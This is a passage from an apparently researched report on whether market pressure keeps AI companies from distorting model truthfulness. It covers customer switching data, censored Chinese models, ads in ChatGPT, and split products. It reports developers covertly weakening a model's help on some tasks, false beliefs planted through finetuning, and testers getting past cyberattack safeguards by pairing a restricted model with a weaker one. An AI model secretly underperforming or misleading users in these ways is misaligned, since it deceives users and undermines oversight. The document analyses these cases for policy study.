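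Kulveit remained concerned that if a developer admits to lying in finetuning, the model may start to doubt everything it learns that way. A model's original training data inevitably contains lies and propaganda, but finetuning comes more directly from the developer. He also doubted that developers could deceive models in research and still be trusted by models in use, since a model often can't tell which situation it is in.

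The comparison with students is incomplete because students can read other textbooks, while a developer selects, directly or indirectly, almost everything a model learns from. Naming the affected subjects would help, but the model would still have to rely on the developer's claim that the list was complete.

Marks also disputed that the beliefs were brittle. When his team told a model about the method and asked it to answer truthfully, it still gave the planted answers. However, Slocum and colleagues, using stricter probes, could usually distinguish implanted technical falsehoods from truths, and a false storage temperature is this kind of claim. The model therefore retains some trace of the difference, and a more capable model might learn to use it. If it then began to doubt its training in general, customers might see it hesitate and check needlessly in unrelated work.

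### Policies on deceiving models and users

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* calls for a principled policy on when to be honest with AI systems. Its author, Lukas Finnveden, wants developers to be able to make credible offers to models in return for their help, which is hard when developers routinely test models with invented situations.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns this into a sample policy. A developer that adopted it would reserve a special pair of tags for important messages to its models and promise not to lie between them, with narrow exceptions. It would also promise not to make deceptive offers of cooperation to models that don't know about the policy. As drafted, these rules would still allow a developer to plant a false storage temperature, because they cover only certain kinds of communication, not everything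 a model learns.

Anthropic's published guidelines allow Claude to refuse to reveal a confidential system prompt, but say it should not claim that no such prompt exists. Claude must never give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties, and it can always meet this requirement by refusing. It also should not sabotage legitimate tasks from Anthropic, a business customer or a user, or secretly hold back effort on them. The guidelines therefore favour an open refusal over a deliberately bad answer.

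Anthropic also promises to "tell Claude the things it needs to know about its situation". That could reasonably include telling it that some of its beliefs are false, though not necessarily which ones. But the rules on deception and sabotage cover what Claude does knowingly. If its developer planted a false storage temperature, Claude could follow those rules and still mislead the vaccine researcher, because it would believe what it said.

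## Whether customers notice distortion and switch

A company that distorts its model loses a lot of money only if customers find out and take their work elsewhere. In the formula for annual loss, *s* measures this effect as the revenue lost per dollar of failed work. Economists have begun to measure how readily customers move between models. In a few cases, such as Chinese models and Grok, the distortion was public knowledge and customers could have left.

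### How readily customers change models

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records from two services. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of competing models through a single API. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, offered fewer models, and most of its customers used OpenAI's. However, Azure's customers were probably larger and more established businesses than OpenRouter's.

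OpenRouter's customers changed models quickly. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of the tokens, up from about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year. A customer who disliked one company's model therefore had good alternatives.

However, many customers who changed models stayed with the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and rival models lost hardly any customers. Fradkin (2025) had found the same thing earlier that year in *Demand for LLMs*. He also found that developers preferred Claude 3.7 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Claude cost more ($3 per million tokens against $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% against 72.9%). The developers may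 have valued some quality that the benchmark missed, liked the brand, or used coding tools that worked best with Claude.

Fradkin concluded that multihoming, in which one customer uses several competing models at the same time, was common. But he looked at the combined usage of four popular apps, and each person using an app may have stuck to one model. In Azure's records, which cover individual firms, the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent more than 90% of their tokens to a single model, so Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting. Many may also have been comparing one OpenAI model with another, though some could have bought Claude or Gemini elsewhere, which Azure's records wouldn't show.

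*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, measured how many users of a model came back in later months. Most groups of new users shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it five months later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users had found the first model that could do a particular job and then built their software around it. Some DeepSeek users left and came back within a few months, presumably after trying the alternatives. The researchers could not read any prompts or answers, so they don't know whether false answers drove anyone away.

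OpenRouter's users also differ from most people who use AI. They are mostly app developers, often at young companies, and nearly half of their tokens go to programming. They can try another model without opening a new account or rewriting much software. People who use the ChatGPT or Gemini apps don't appear in the data. Customers in general therefore probably change models less readily than OpenRouter's figures suggest. Few OpenRouter users would also have reason to ask about a massacre or a disputed election.

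### What customers pay for

Demirer and colleagues estimated how strongly customers respond to price. They compared companies that host the same open-weight model, so that differences in quality between models would not affect the estimate. They found a price elasticity of about 1.1, meaning that when a host's price was 1% higher, customers bought about 1.1% less from it. Some of this response may be due to OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts.

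All of these hosts run the same model, so its answers should be about equally truthful whichever one a customer chooses. The estimate measures how much customers care about price when truthfulness doesn't vary. It can't show how many would leave a model that became less truthful.

Prices for different kinds of work give a hint about what customers value. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens for search engine optimisation but only $0.16 for legal work, where one would expect accuracy to matter more. The low price for legal work may be because law firms probably buy most of their AI elsewhere, and because some legal tasks, such as sorting documents, are simple. Customers also seemed content with weaker models for checking simple facts. The models they used for trivia questions had an average score of 0.37 on a general index of ability, compared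 with 0.51 for programming.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, estimated which products customers switch to when a price changes. Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products and followed them for 27 weeks, up to February 2026. When the price of one product rose by 10%, use of a typical rival of the same type (open-weight or proprietary) rose by about 1.3%, while use of a typical rival of the other type rose by less than 0.1%.

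If customers respond to censorship as they respond to price, someone who gives up a Chinese open-weight model will usually choose another open-weight model. Many of the best ones are also Chinese, and their developers follow the same government's rules, so a customer could switch and get much the same account of Tiananmen. But a customer who left because of censorship would presumably look for a model without it, so Lisk's estimate may not apply.

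### American companies and Chinese models

American companies have adopted Chinese models even though the models' censorship has been public knowledge since early 2025. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on competition with China published a joint report on the reasons. The models are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to the summary in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Mark Montgomery of FDD, the think tank that wants stricter rules on AI accuracy, told Smalley that companies will always "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

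Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to answer guests and hosts in about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It also uses Qwen to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Its chief executive had called the model "fast and cheap". In April, the House Homeland Security Committee warned him in a letter that Chinese models censor and manipulate information. Airbnb later told the committee's investigators that it was still using Qwen. In October, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

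Airbnb's decision makes sense if its guests ask about refunds and door codes. It suggests that a buyer will accept false or missing answers on subjects its customers never raise, as the third position predicts. It doesn't show that Airbnb would accept a model that misstated its refund policy. Airbnb also customised the model, and further training sometimes weakens censorship.

The other possible reasons for staying or leaving look like this:

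- **Price.** Airbnb and DoorDash, a food delivery company, said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. They downloaded the models and paid only to run them.
- **Capability.** The best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking cited by the committees, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).
- **Security.** Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, which the committees accept greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.
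- **Politics.** The committees' Republican chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. That would make some companies switch because of where a model comes from, even if its answers were accurate.

The difficulty of switching doesn't explain why the companies stayed. DoorDash said it might need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, but could replace most of the others almost immediately.

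Airbnb and DoorDash pay the developers nothing, so the developers would lose no revenue even if both companies noticed distortion and stopped using the models. Their leaving would therefore not punish the developers in the way the commercial argument requires, though a developer might still lose influence or future customers for its paid services.

Chinese models are also popular on OpenRouter, where customers usually pay. In the week ending November 22, 2026, six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on the platform, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. A year earlier, only one of the nine most popular models was Chinese.

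Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on software implementation, their largest spending category, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, received 10.1%, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site. Customers seem to use Chinese models for large amounts of cheap work and to pay more for American ones when a job is difficult. They may choose Claude because it writes better code, which is a kind of accuracy, but these figures are not evidence that they are avoiding censorship.

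### Grok's growth and ChatGPT's falling share

Grok grew quickly despite its scandals in 2025. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that its share of daily US users of chatbot apps rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% in January 2026, based on app usage estimates from the company Apptopia. *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (Reuters, 2026) cites slightly different Apptopia estimates, in which Grok's share rose from 1.9% to 17.8%.

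Part of the rise came during another scandal, around the turn of the year, when people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and minors without their consent. Grok's share of daily users rose from 12% in December to 15.2% in January, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Some people may have come for the image tools, and the publicity may have attracted others.

Business customers did not obviously avoid xAI either. In late August 2025, about seven weeks after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap model for programmers. Demirer and colleagues found that it overtook Anthropic's models as the most popular for programming on OpenRouter. Programmers have little reason to care what a chatbot posts on a social network if the model's code passes their tests.

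The scandals may still have slowed Grok's growth, and a comparison of one January with the next would not show a brief fall in July. People also had other reasons to try Grok, such as new models, free access and its place inside X, Musk's social network, and some may have liked its politics.

Grok's growth continued into 2026. Its features had 117 million monthly users at the end of March, up from 89 million three months earlier, according to a filing by SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, reported in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). By December, growth had largely stalled, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). Rival chatbots were also improving, so the stall is weak evidence of a delayed reaction to Grok's falsehoods in 2025.

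ChatGPT's share of users fell over the same year, but this doesn't necessarily mean that customers left, because Apptopia estimates that the whole market for chatbot apps grew by 152%. If that estimate covers the same users as the shares, the number of people using each app changed as follows.

| Chatbot | Share in January 2025 | Share in January 2026 | Implied change in users |
|---|---|---|---|
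| ChatGPT | 69.1% | 45.3% | Up about 65% |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 25.2% | About 4 times as many |
| Grok | 1.6% | 15.2% | About 24 times as many |

ChatGPT could therefore have lost a third of its share without any users leaving, if newcomers chose other chatbots. Apptopia attributes the fall to capable new competitors. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini. Apptopia had already put ChatGPT below 50% in January, so the two must have measured the market differently.

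ChatGPT's figures are also consistent with opposite conclusions about whether users want truthfulness. People who left after the flattering GPT-4o update or the colder GPT-5 might have wanted a more honest chatbot or a more agreeable one, or they might have switched to Gemini simply because it was already on their phones.

A boycott can be easier to interpret than a change in market share, because the people who join one usually say why. But a boycott over a company's owner, political donations or military contracts would not penalize the company for false answers, and the people who joined might switch to a less accurate chatbot. A boycott would support the commercial argument only if it targeted a model's false answers and enough paying customers joined and stayed away.

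### Why distortion is hard to notice

Customers can't switch because of a distortion they haven't noticed. Economists call a product or service a "credence good" if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. Many of a model's answers are credence goods. A parent who asks a chatbot which of two history textbooks is more accurate may act on the answer for years without learning whether it was right.

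A slant is even harder to notice when it matches what customers already believe. Gentzkow and Shapiro's analysis of newspapers suggests that these customers may think less of a truthful model. Suppose that 70% of a chatbot's users in some country believe the official account of a massacre, and the company corrects its model. If one in 50 of those users leaves in annoyance, the company loses 1.4% of its users there. If the correction stops one in 50 of the other users from leaving over the false account, the company retains only 0.6%. The company would therefore do better to keep the false account, even though some customers notice it and switch.

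Customers who compare models' benchmark scores before buying will rarely learn how the models handle contested facts. Demirer and colleagues used an index of ability that combines eight benchmarks covering graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, following instructions, reasoning about long documents and broad academic knowledge. None is designed to test whether a model gives a government's false version of events. The House committees also warn that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

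Sometimes customers don't know whose model they are using. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. IANS reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A programmer who had decided to avoid Chinese models could have been using one without knowing it.

### What would make switching more effective

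Customers could catch more distortions by giving two models the same work. Suppose an insurer asks two agents to estimate the risk of fighting near each of 20 warehouses in one country. If neither agent has a consistent slant, each should give the lower estimate about half the time. If one gives the lower estimate for 17 of the 20, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a split at least that uneven would happen only about one time in 400. Comparing overall success rates instead would take thousands of tasks.

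The comparison can't show which agent is wrong, so someone still has to check the evidence. It also fails if both agents have the same slant, which is more likely if the insurer chose two Chinese models or if both learned from the same one-sided sources. Most of the firms in Azure's records would also have had to change their habits to make the comparison, since using a second model for a few experiments is different from giving it the same task as the first.

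An independent auditor could test models for distortion on behalf of many customers. If it tested 100 contested subjects with 230 tasks each, at $2 per task, testing one model would cost $46,000. That is too much for a small charity, but only $46 each if 1,000 customers share it. The auditor would need to choose subjects where the evidence is clear and publish its questions and reasoning, or buyers would have no more reason to trust it than to trust the developer. It would also need to test the product that customers receive, including the system prompt and any search tools, and repeat the test after updates.

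Gray Swan's tracker could become useful for studying whether customers switch because of distortion, since it already covers ideological bias. But if customers leave the models that score worst, researchers will need to separate the effect of the bias scores from that of the cheating scores, which matter more to most businesses.

Contracts could make it harder or easier to act on what an audit finds. Suppose the insurer has agreed to spend at least $3 million over three years and discovers a distortion after six months, when it has spent $500,000. It still owes $2.5 million, so it will probably stay and work around the problem. Anthropic has been moving large customers into contracts of this general kind. A better contract for the insurer would let it leave without paying the rest if an auditor found a distortion that the seller hadn't disclosed. It could also require the seller to say which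 model the product uses and to give notice of changes that affect particular subjects.

The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", similar to the first of these requirements, that would identify the models inside a product and their origins. This would have helped Cursor's customers. But a model's origin is only a rough guide to its truthfulness, and a list of components would not reveal that an American company had told its model to favour a sponsor.

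### The missing experiment

No dataset yet shows customers switching because of a measured change in a model's truthfulness. The market studies track usage and price but don't measure truthfulness, and the studies of censorship measure only what models say. OpenAI's trials of its sycophantic update came fairly close because they measured how often people came back, but they did not show whether anyone left for a competitor.

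Open-weight models allow a better experiment. A host could remove the political alignment from a general-purpose model, as Hirundo did with Qwen3-Coder, offer the original and altered versions at the same price and speed, and randomly assign each new customer to one of them. If about 40% of customers normally stay for five months, the host would need about 1,500 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 35%.

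The host could tell half of each group which version they had. If customers left the censored model only when told it was censored, that would suggest they care about censorship but don't notice it, and audits could help. If they stayed even when told, better information would make little difference. Results might also vary by customer type, so the host should recruit forecasters and journalists as well as the programmers who make up much of OpenRouter's business.

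## Whether a company can sell honest analysis and curated answers separately

A company is unlikely to lose many customers over a distorted model if it sells an undistorted version to those who would object. Suppose it earns $10 billion a year, and a government offers it access to a new market worth $100 million a year if its model blames the rebels for the 1987 shelling. In the earlier example, a distortion that spoiled 30% of the tasks on its subject cost $600 million a year because it reached every customer. If the distortion reaches only the new market, the same formula gives a loss of $6 million a year, and the company gains $94 million by agreeing. The commercial argument for truthfulness therefore holds only if keeping the two versions separate is difficult or risky.

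### How one model becomes several products

Companies usually adapt one trained model for different kinds of customers instead of training a new one for each. They change the software around the model or alter its parameters slightly for one group.

| Method | How it creates a separate product | What the company has to keep doing |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | One group's requests carry extra instructions | Check that each new model still follows them |
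| Filter | A separate program blocks some requests or sends them to another model | Run the program on every request and correct its mistakes |
| Finetuning | One group gets altered parameters | Repeat the training and testing for each new model |
| Hosting | Another company or data centre runs the model with its own prompts and filters | Pay for servers, including spare ones for busy hours |
| Access rules | Only customers who pass a check can use a version | Vet applicants and stop them from sharing accounts |

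Prompts are the cheapest way to curate a model's answers. According to paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens in September 2026, or $0.25 per million for text the service had stored from earlier requests. At those prices, a 500-token instruction to give the official account of the shelling would add between $125 and $5,000 to the price of a million requests.

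Testing probably costs more, because a company has to repeat it for every release. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. A company that kept the same schedule and made 20 national editions of each model would have had to test 60 editions in that time.

A company can finetune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and leaving the original parameters unchanged. It can then keep one copy of the main model in memory and apply a different adapter for each group of customers.

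### DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's chatbot on different services

The same model can give very different answers depending on who runs it. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put 100 questions in ten categories, all sensitive in China, to eight models. The eight included DeepSeek-R1 twice, once from DeepSeek's own service and once from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, as well as Meta's chatbot and Llama 4 Maverick, the open-weight model from the same family.

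The researchers measured how far each model's answers differed from the other models'. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated the distances between them. They also had two AI judges grade each answer on a scale from factual to openly censored. They repeated the test with 100 questions on sensitive American subjects and 50 about Meta. For each judge, the table shows how many points higher each model scored than its peers on a ten-point scale.

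| Questions | Model and service | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek | +6.0 | +7.0 |
| China | DeepSeek-R1 from Amazon | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| United States | DeepSeek-R1 from either company | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Meta | Meta's chatbot | +2.75 | +2.5 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick from Amazon | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A company can curate what its own public chatbot says about a government, or about the company itself, while other customers get much more ordinary answers from a model of the same name. The American questions show that DeepSeek's service did not give odd answers about politics in general. But R1 from DeepSeek also gave unusual answers about censorship by Meta, a subject unrelated to China. The rules for one subject may have affected its answers about another.

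The method can't identify the cause. DeepSeek and Meta might have used a prompt, a filter or additional training. The method also measures how unusual an answer is, not whether it is false. Most of the comparison models were Western, and if they all made the same mistake, a model that answered correctly would look suspicious. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that a different set of models could produce different results.

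R1's clean result on Amazon's service seems to conflict with CrowdStrike's finding that R1, when run from its downloaded weights, often refused to write code for Falun Gong. Part of the explanation could be that the judges' scores are medians. If R1 had censored 40 of its 100 answers on Amazon's service, the median could still have been zero. The distances are averages, which could hide less censorship. R1's average distance from the other models was 0.056 on DeepSeek's service and 0.029 on Amazon's, compared with about 0.027 for the other six models. By a rough estimate, five heavily censored answers out of 100 would be enough to explain why R1's figure on Amazon's service was slightly higher than that of the other six.

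More likely, the two studies triggered different behaviour. CrowdStrike asked for a program for a banned group, while Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked for information. A model can easily refuse one request and fulfil the other, just as Zhipu's GLM-Z1-9B answered questions in English that it refused in Chinese. R1's weights seem to contain some censorship that only certain requests trigger, and DeepSeek's service adds much more. A customer who moves to Amazon avoids the censorship added by the service but not any in the weights.

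Arbabi and Kerschbaum also showed how easily finetuning can create a curated version. They trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of answers from DeepSeek's service and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The more DeepSeek answers in the mixture, the further the model moved from its peers, and the change was detectable after a single pass through the data. The work needed only one graphics processor. A frontier model would need many more, which a large company has.

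### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which is less restricted. Customers must pass a check to use Mythos, but both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

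When Anthropic launched the first Fable in June, it said that separate AI systems, called classifiers, look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead, and the service notifies the user. More than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the older model.

This gives users different levels of access without deceiving them. A virologist who uses Fable may get a weaker answer, but knows that it came from another model and can apply for Mythos. Some of what Mythos finds also reaches people who can't use it directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 says that the model's abilities power Claude Security, a product available to all Enterprise customers.

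Even an honest split has side effects, because its filters can interfere with unrelated work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents on 66 difficult technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. paddo points out that the test covers subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, but not cybersecurity. The difference is less than twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain, but Anthropic attributes it to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. A filter for political subjects would probably make similar mistakes. For example, one meant for questions about the 1987 shelling might also catch an insurer's report on artillery damage to a warehouse.

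The replacement model can be worse in ways nobody intended. In one of Anthropic's tests, attackers tried to hijack Fable 5.1 while it worked as a coding agent. The safeguards sent 64% of the requests to a weaker model. All the successful attacks came through that model, and none came through Fable 5.1's own 2,826 answers.

### Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5

For a short time in June, Anthropic's split also affected honesty. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted a passage from Fable 5's system card about requests for help developing frontier language models. Fable would answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. The methods could include changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, or adding small finetuned changes to its parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and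 fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

A customer could therefore have paid for Fable's full ability and received deliberately weakened help. Even if Fable stated nothing false, the customer would have been wrong about what they were getting. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers objected within hours. Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

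Anthropic's explanation, which Willison also quoted, implies that a hidden safeguard, though less honest, took less time to build than a visible one. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so a developer needs time to make it robust. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false alarms.

The reaction partly supports the commercial argument, because many of the critics would never have met the limits in their own work. But they knew about the limits only because Anthropic had published them, on one of 319 pages. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a company could use the same methods without disclosing them, making an honest model less honest on one subject or only for members of one political party. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Forethought suggests that companies promise not to make such hidden changes, and publish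 standards for the whole system a customer uses as well as for the model inside it.

### ChatGPT with and without advertising

OpenAI shows ads in the free version of ChatGPT and the low-cost Go plan, but not in the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users*. OpenAI also keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. By October 2026, the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

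OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If it keeps this promise, free users and businesses get equally truthful answers, and free users also see a labelled link underneath. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, is sceptical because OpenAI has reserved the right to introduce new formats and "objectives". He expects the simple links to become much more sophisticated, as they did at Google and Facebook.

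OpenAI's separate free and business plans make it easy to bias answers for only some users. The company could add a few sentences like those in Wu and colleagues' flight-booking tests to the free version's system prompt, and its business customers would never receive the biased recommendations.

Outsiders could test whether advertising affects ChatGPT's recommendations. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the ads, but a test of the answers would need a different comparison. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, so a tester could ask the same questions with ads on and off and count how often ChatGPT recommends an advertiser. If the rate rose from 10% with ads off to 15% with ads on, about 690 questions in each setting would normally be enough to detect the increase. The test would miss a bias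 that OpenAI applied to all free users, whatever their ad settings.

### Government editions

Most government editions also divide users by what they can access. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 so that American agencies could run ChatGPT inside their own secure cloud systems. Anthropic announced Claude Gov, for national security agencies, that June, and said its models would refuse less often when handling classified material. An intelligence analyst can get help that a member of the public can't, but this doesn't require the public version to say anything false.

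Separate editions make it easier for a company to obey a government's content rules without changing the model for other customers. Executive Order 14319, for example, requires ideological neutrality in the models that federal agencies buy. A company could comply by adding a system prompt only to the version it sells to agencies. Depending on the prompt, that version could be more or less accurate than the ordinary one.

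An official history would fit more naturally in an edition for a country's citizens than in one for its civil servants. In May 2025, OpenAI offered to work with governments on customised versions of ChatGPT for their citizens, adapted to the local language and culture. Adaptation can be harmless, such as using the country's school curriculum or tax rules. But the same arrangement would suit a government that wanted the public to hear the official death toll from 1987 while its planners used an accurate model to estimate how many hospital beds a new war would require.

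### Perplexity's R1 1776

R1 1776 comes closest to a direct split between truth and falsehood. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, released this altered version of DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025. According to eWeek, its staff said they couldn't use R1's reasoning without first reducing its bias and censorship. The censorship affected commercial work as well as history. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor who asks what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan.

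According to the software directory There's An AI For That, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected about 40,000 prompts from users in several languages, and trained R1 further to answer them directly. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the description published with the model, says that human and AI judges checked the answers to more than 1,000 questions, and that the model kept its reasoning ability. The judges mainly looked for evasive or sanitised answers, so a confident answer with a wrong date could presumably have passed.

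Perplexity, a business customer, wanted uncensored analysis and paid to get it, as the commercial argument predicts. But DeepSeek paid none of the cost. It could obey Chinese rules on its own service and publish weights that foreign companies corrected themselves. Perplexity would have to repeat the work whenever it wanted to use a newer DeepSeek model.

### Models with different political outlooks

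Companies could also let customers choose a slant. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, discusses this option. Hall and two colleagues asked 24 models 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Companies could respond by offering several models with different political views, so that no company seems to dictate values to everyone. Hall likes that people would have a choice but worries that a model chosen for its values might tell people only what they already believe.

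Some of these editions would not need to say anything false. A conservative and a liberal edition could agree on how many people each American state has executed and still argue for opposite conclusions about the death penalty. But two editions could not honestly give different death tolls for the same shelling. A company could let its editions differ in emphasis and argument while testing that they all give the same answers to factual questions.

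Demand for partisan editions may also be weaker than it seems. When Hall's team told models to be neutral, people trusted the answers more and said they would be more likely to use the model. However, the participants rated answers that researchers had chosen, and a person who talks to a chatbot every day might come to prefer one that agrees with them.

### China's internal reference reports

China's government has long kept candid information separate from curated information. Since 1949, the state news agency, Xinhua, has produced *Neibu Cankao* ("Internal Reference"), a confidential bulletin for officials. Xinhua's reporters wrote public news that followed the party line, but could send accounts of strikes, food shortages and abuses by local officials to the bulletin. The most senior officials received the most sensitive reports. The system has lasted for decades, so an organisation can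 evidently keep telling the public one thing and its leaders another.

But the internal reports were not reliably honest. The Great Leap Forward, an economic campaign that began in 1958, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Some of the bulletin's reports during the campaign mentioned hunger, but others never reached the bulletin. Yang Jisheng, a former Xinhua journalist, interviewed a colleague, Lu Baoguo, for *Tombstone* (2008), his history of the famine. Lu had been stationed in Xinyang, one of the worst-hit areas, and had seen corpses by the road while riding a bus. He didn't report them, because he had seen what happened to people who told the truth.

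Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen found a more recent case in *Concealing Corruption* (2018). They obtained a Chinese monitoring office's reports to higher officials about complaints citizens had posted online. The office systematically left out complaints of corruption that implicated local officials or people connected to them. It seldom falsified anything, so a senior official who checked every statement would have found few errors.

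A journalist like Lu worked for both channels and could be punished for what he wrote in either. A model has no career to protect, and if the curated version differs only in its prompt, the honest one doesn't need to change. But the company's employees, who do have careers, choose the sources that the honest version searches, grade its answers during training and write its tests. If an accurate answer about the shelling might offend a licensing government, they may leave the subject out of all three.

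### When the versions mix

Customers can expose a company that sells honest analysis and curated answers separately by comparing the two versions. If one gives a death toll of 200 and the other gives 3,000, a journalist with access to both could find the discrepancy with one question. When Fable 5 returned in July after a government order forced Anthropic to withdraw it, users thought it had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside testing company took a day to show that the model was unchanged and that the safeguards were sending its hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A small preference for sponsors is much harder to find, because it appears only across hundreds of answers.

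If customers discover that a company sells a curated version elsewhere, the company could lose more revenue than that version brings in. In the example at the start of this section, the company gained $94 million a year by keeping its curated version in one country. If the discovery drove away customers who supplied more than 0.94% of its other $10 billion in revenue, it would have been better off refusing. The risk is smaller if the split is public from the start. DeepSeek's censorship was well known, and people who disliked it could use the model elsewhere. A company might also tell its customers abroad that it was obeying local law, and many of them would probably accept this.

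Determined users can get around a restriction by combining models. Outside testers spent 74 hours trying to get a working cyberattack from Fable 5.1 alone and never succeeded, but they succeeded four times with the help of a second, weaker model. Someone in a country with a curated chatbot could likewise use an open-weight model to rewrite a forbidden question so that it looks harmless.

The honest version can also pick up curated answers from the material it reads. Suppose people use the curated chatbot to write school essays, local news and travel guides, and 40 of the resulting web pages give the official toll of 200, while five independent pages give 3,000. If an insurer's agent searches the web and treats each page as independent and 60% likely to be right, it will calculate that the odds favour the official figure by more than a million to one. If it knew that the 40 pages all came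 from the same instruction in one prompt, it would count them as a single source and favour the higher figure by about five to one.

Pages that copy the curated chatbot's answers may also end up in the training data for the company's next model. The company could log everything the chatbot writes and remove matching text, but this could miss answers that people had edited, and rival companies would have no such log. Many models could then learn a distortion that began as an instruction for one country. The damage would be spread across the industry, so the company responsible would have little financial reason to prevent it.

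### Which distortions are cheap to keep apart

Distortions are easiest to confine to one product when they affect only what a model says about a few subjects. A company can put a false account of a massacre or a preference for certain hotels in the prompt of a free chatbot, where a business customer's agent never encounters it. These are also the distortions that governments and advertisers are most likely to want. Changing a model's whole political outlook is harder, as xAI discovered with Grok.

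Implanted beliefs usually need separate parameters, which are a significant expense in a small market but not in a large one. Slocum and colleagues paid $80 per claim for documents, so at that rate an official history with 50 claims would cost $4,000 before training. Running two extra machines all year at $30 an hour each would cost about $526,000 more. That is about half the revenue from a $1 million market, but only about 0.5% of the revenue from a $100 million one. Adapters could reduce the cost, and Anthropic's plan to use small finetuned changes on 0.03% of Fable's traffic suggests that a company can apply them to individual requests. Sutradhar and Roger's trained prompt field would need no second set of parameters if it worked on stronger models.

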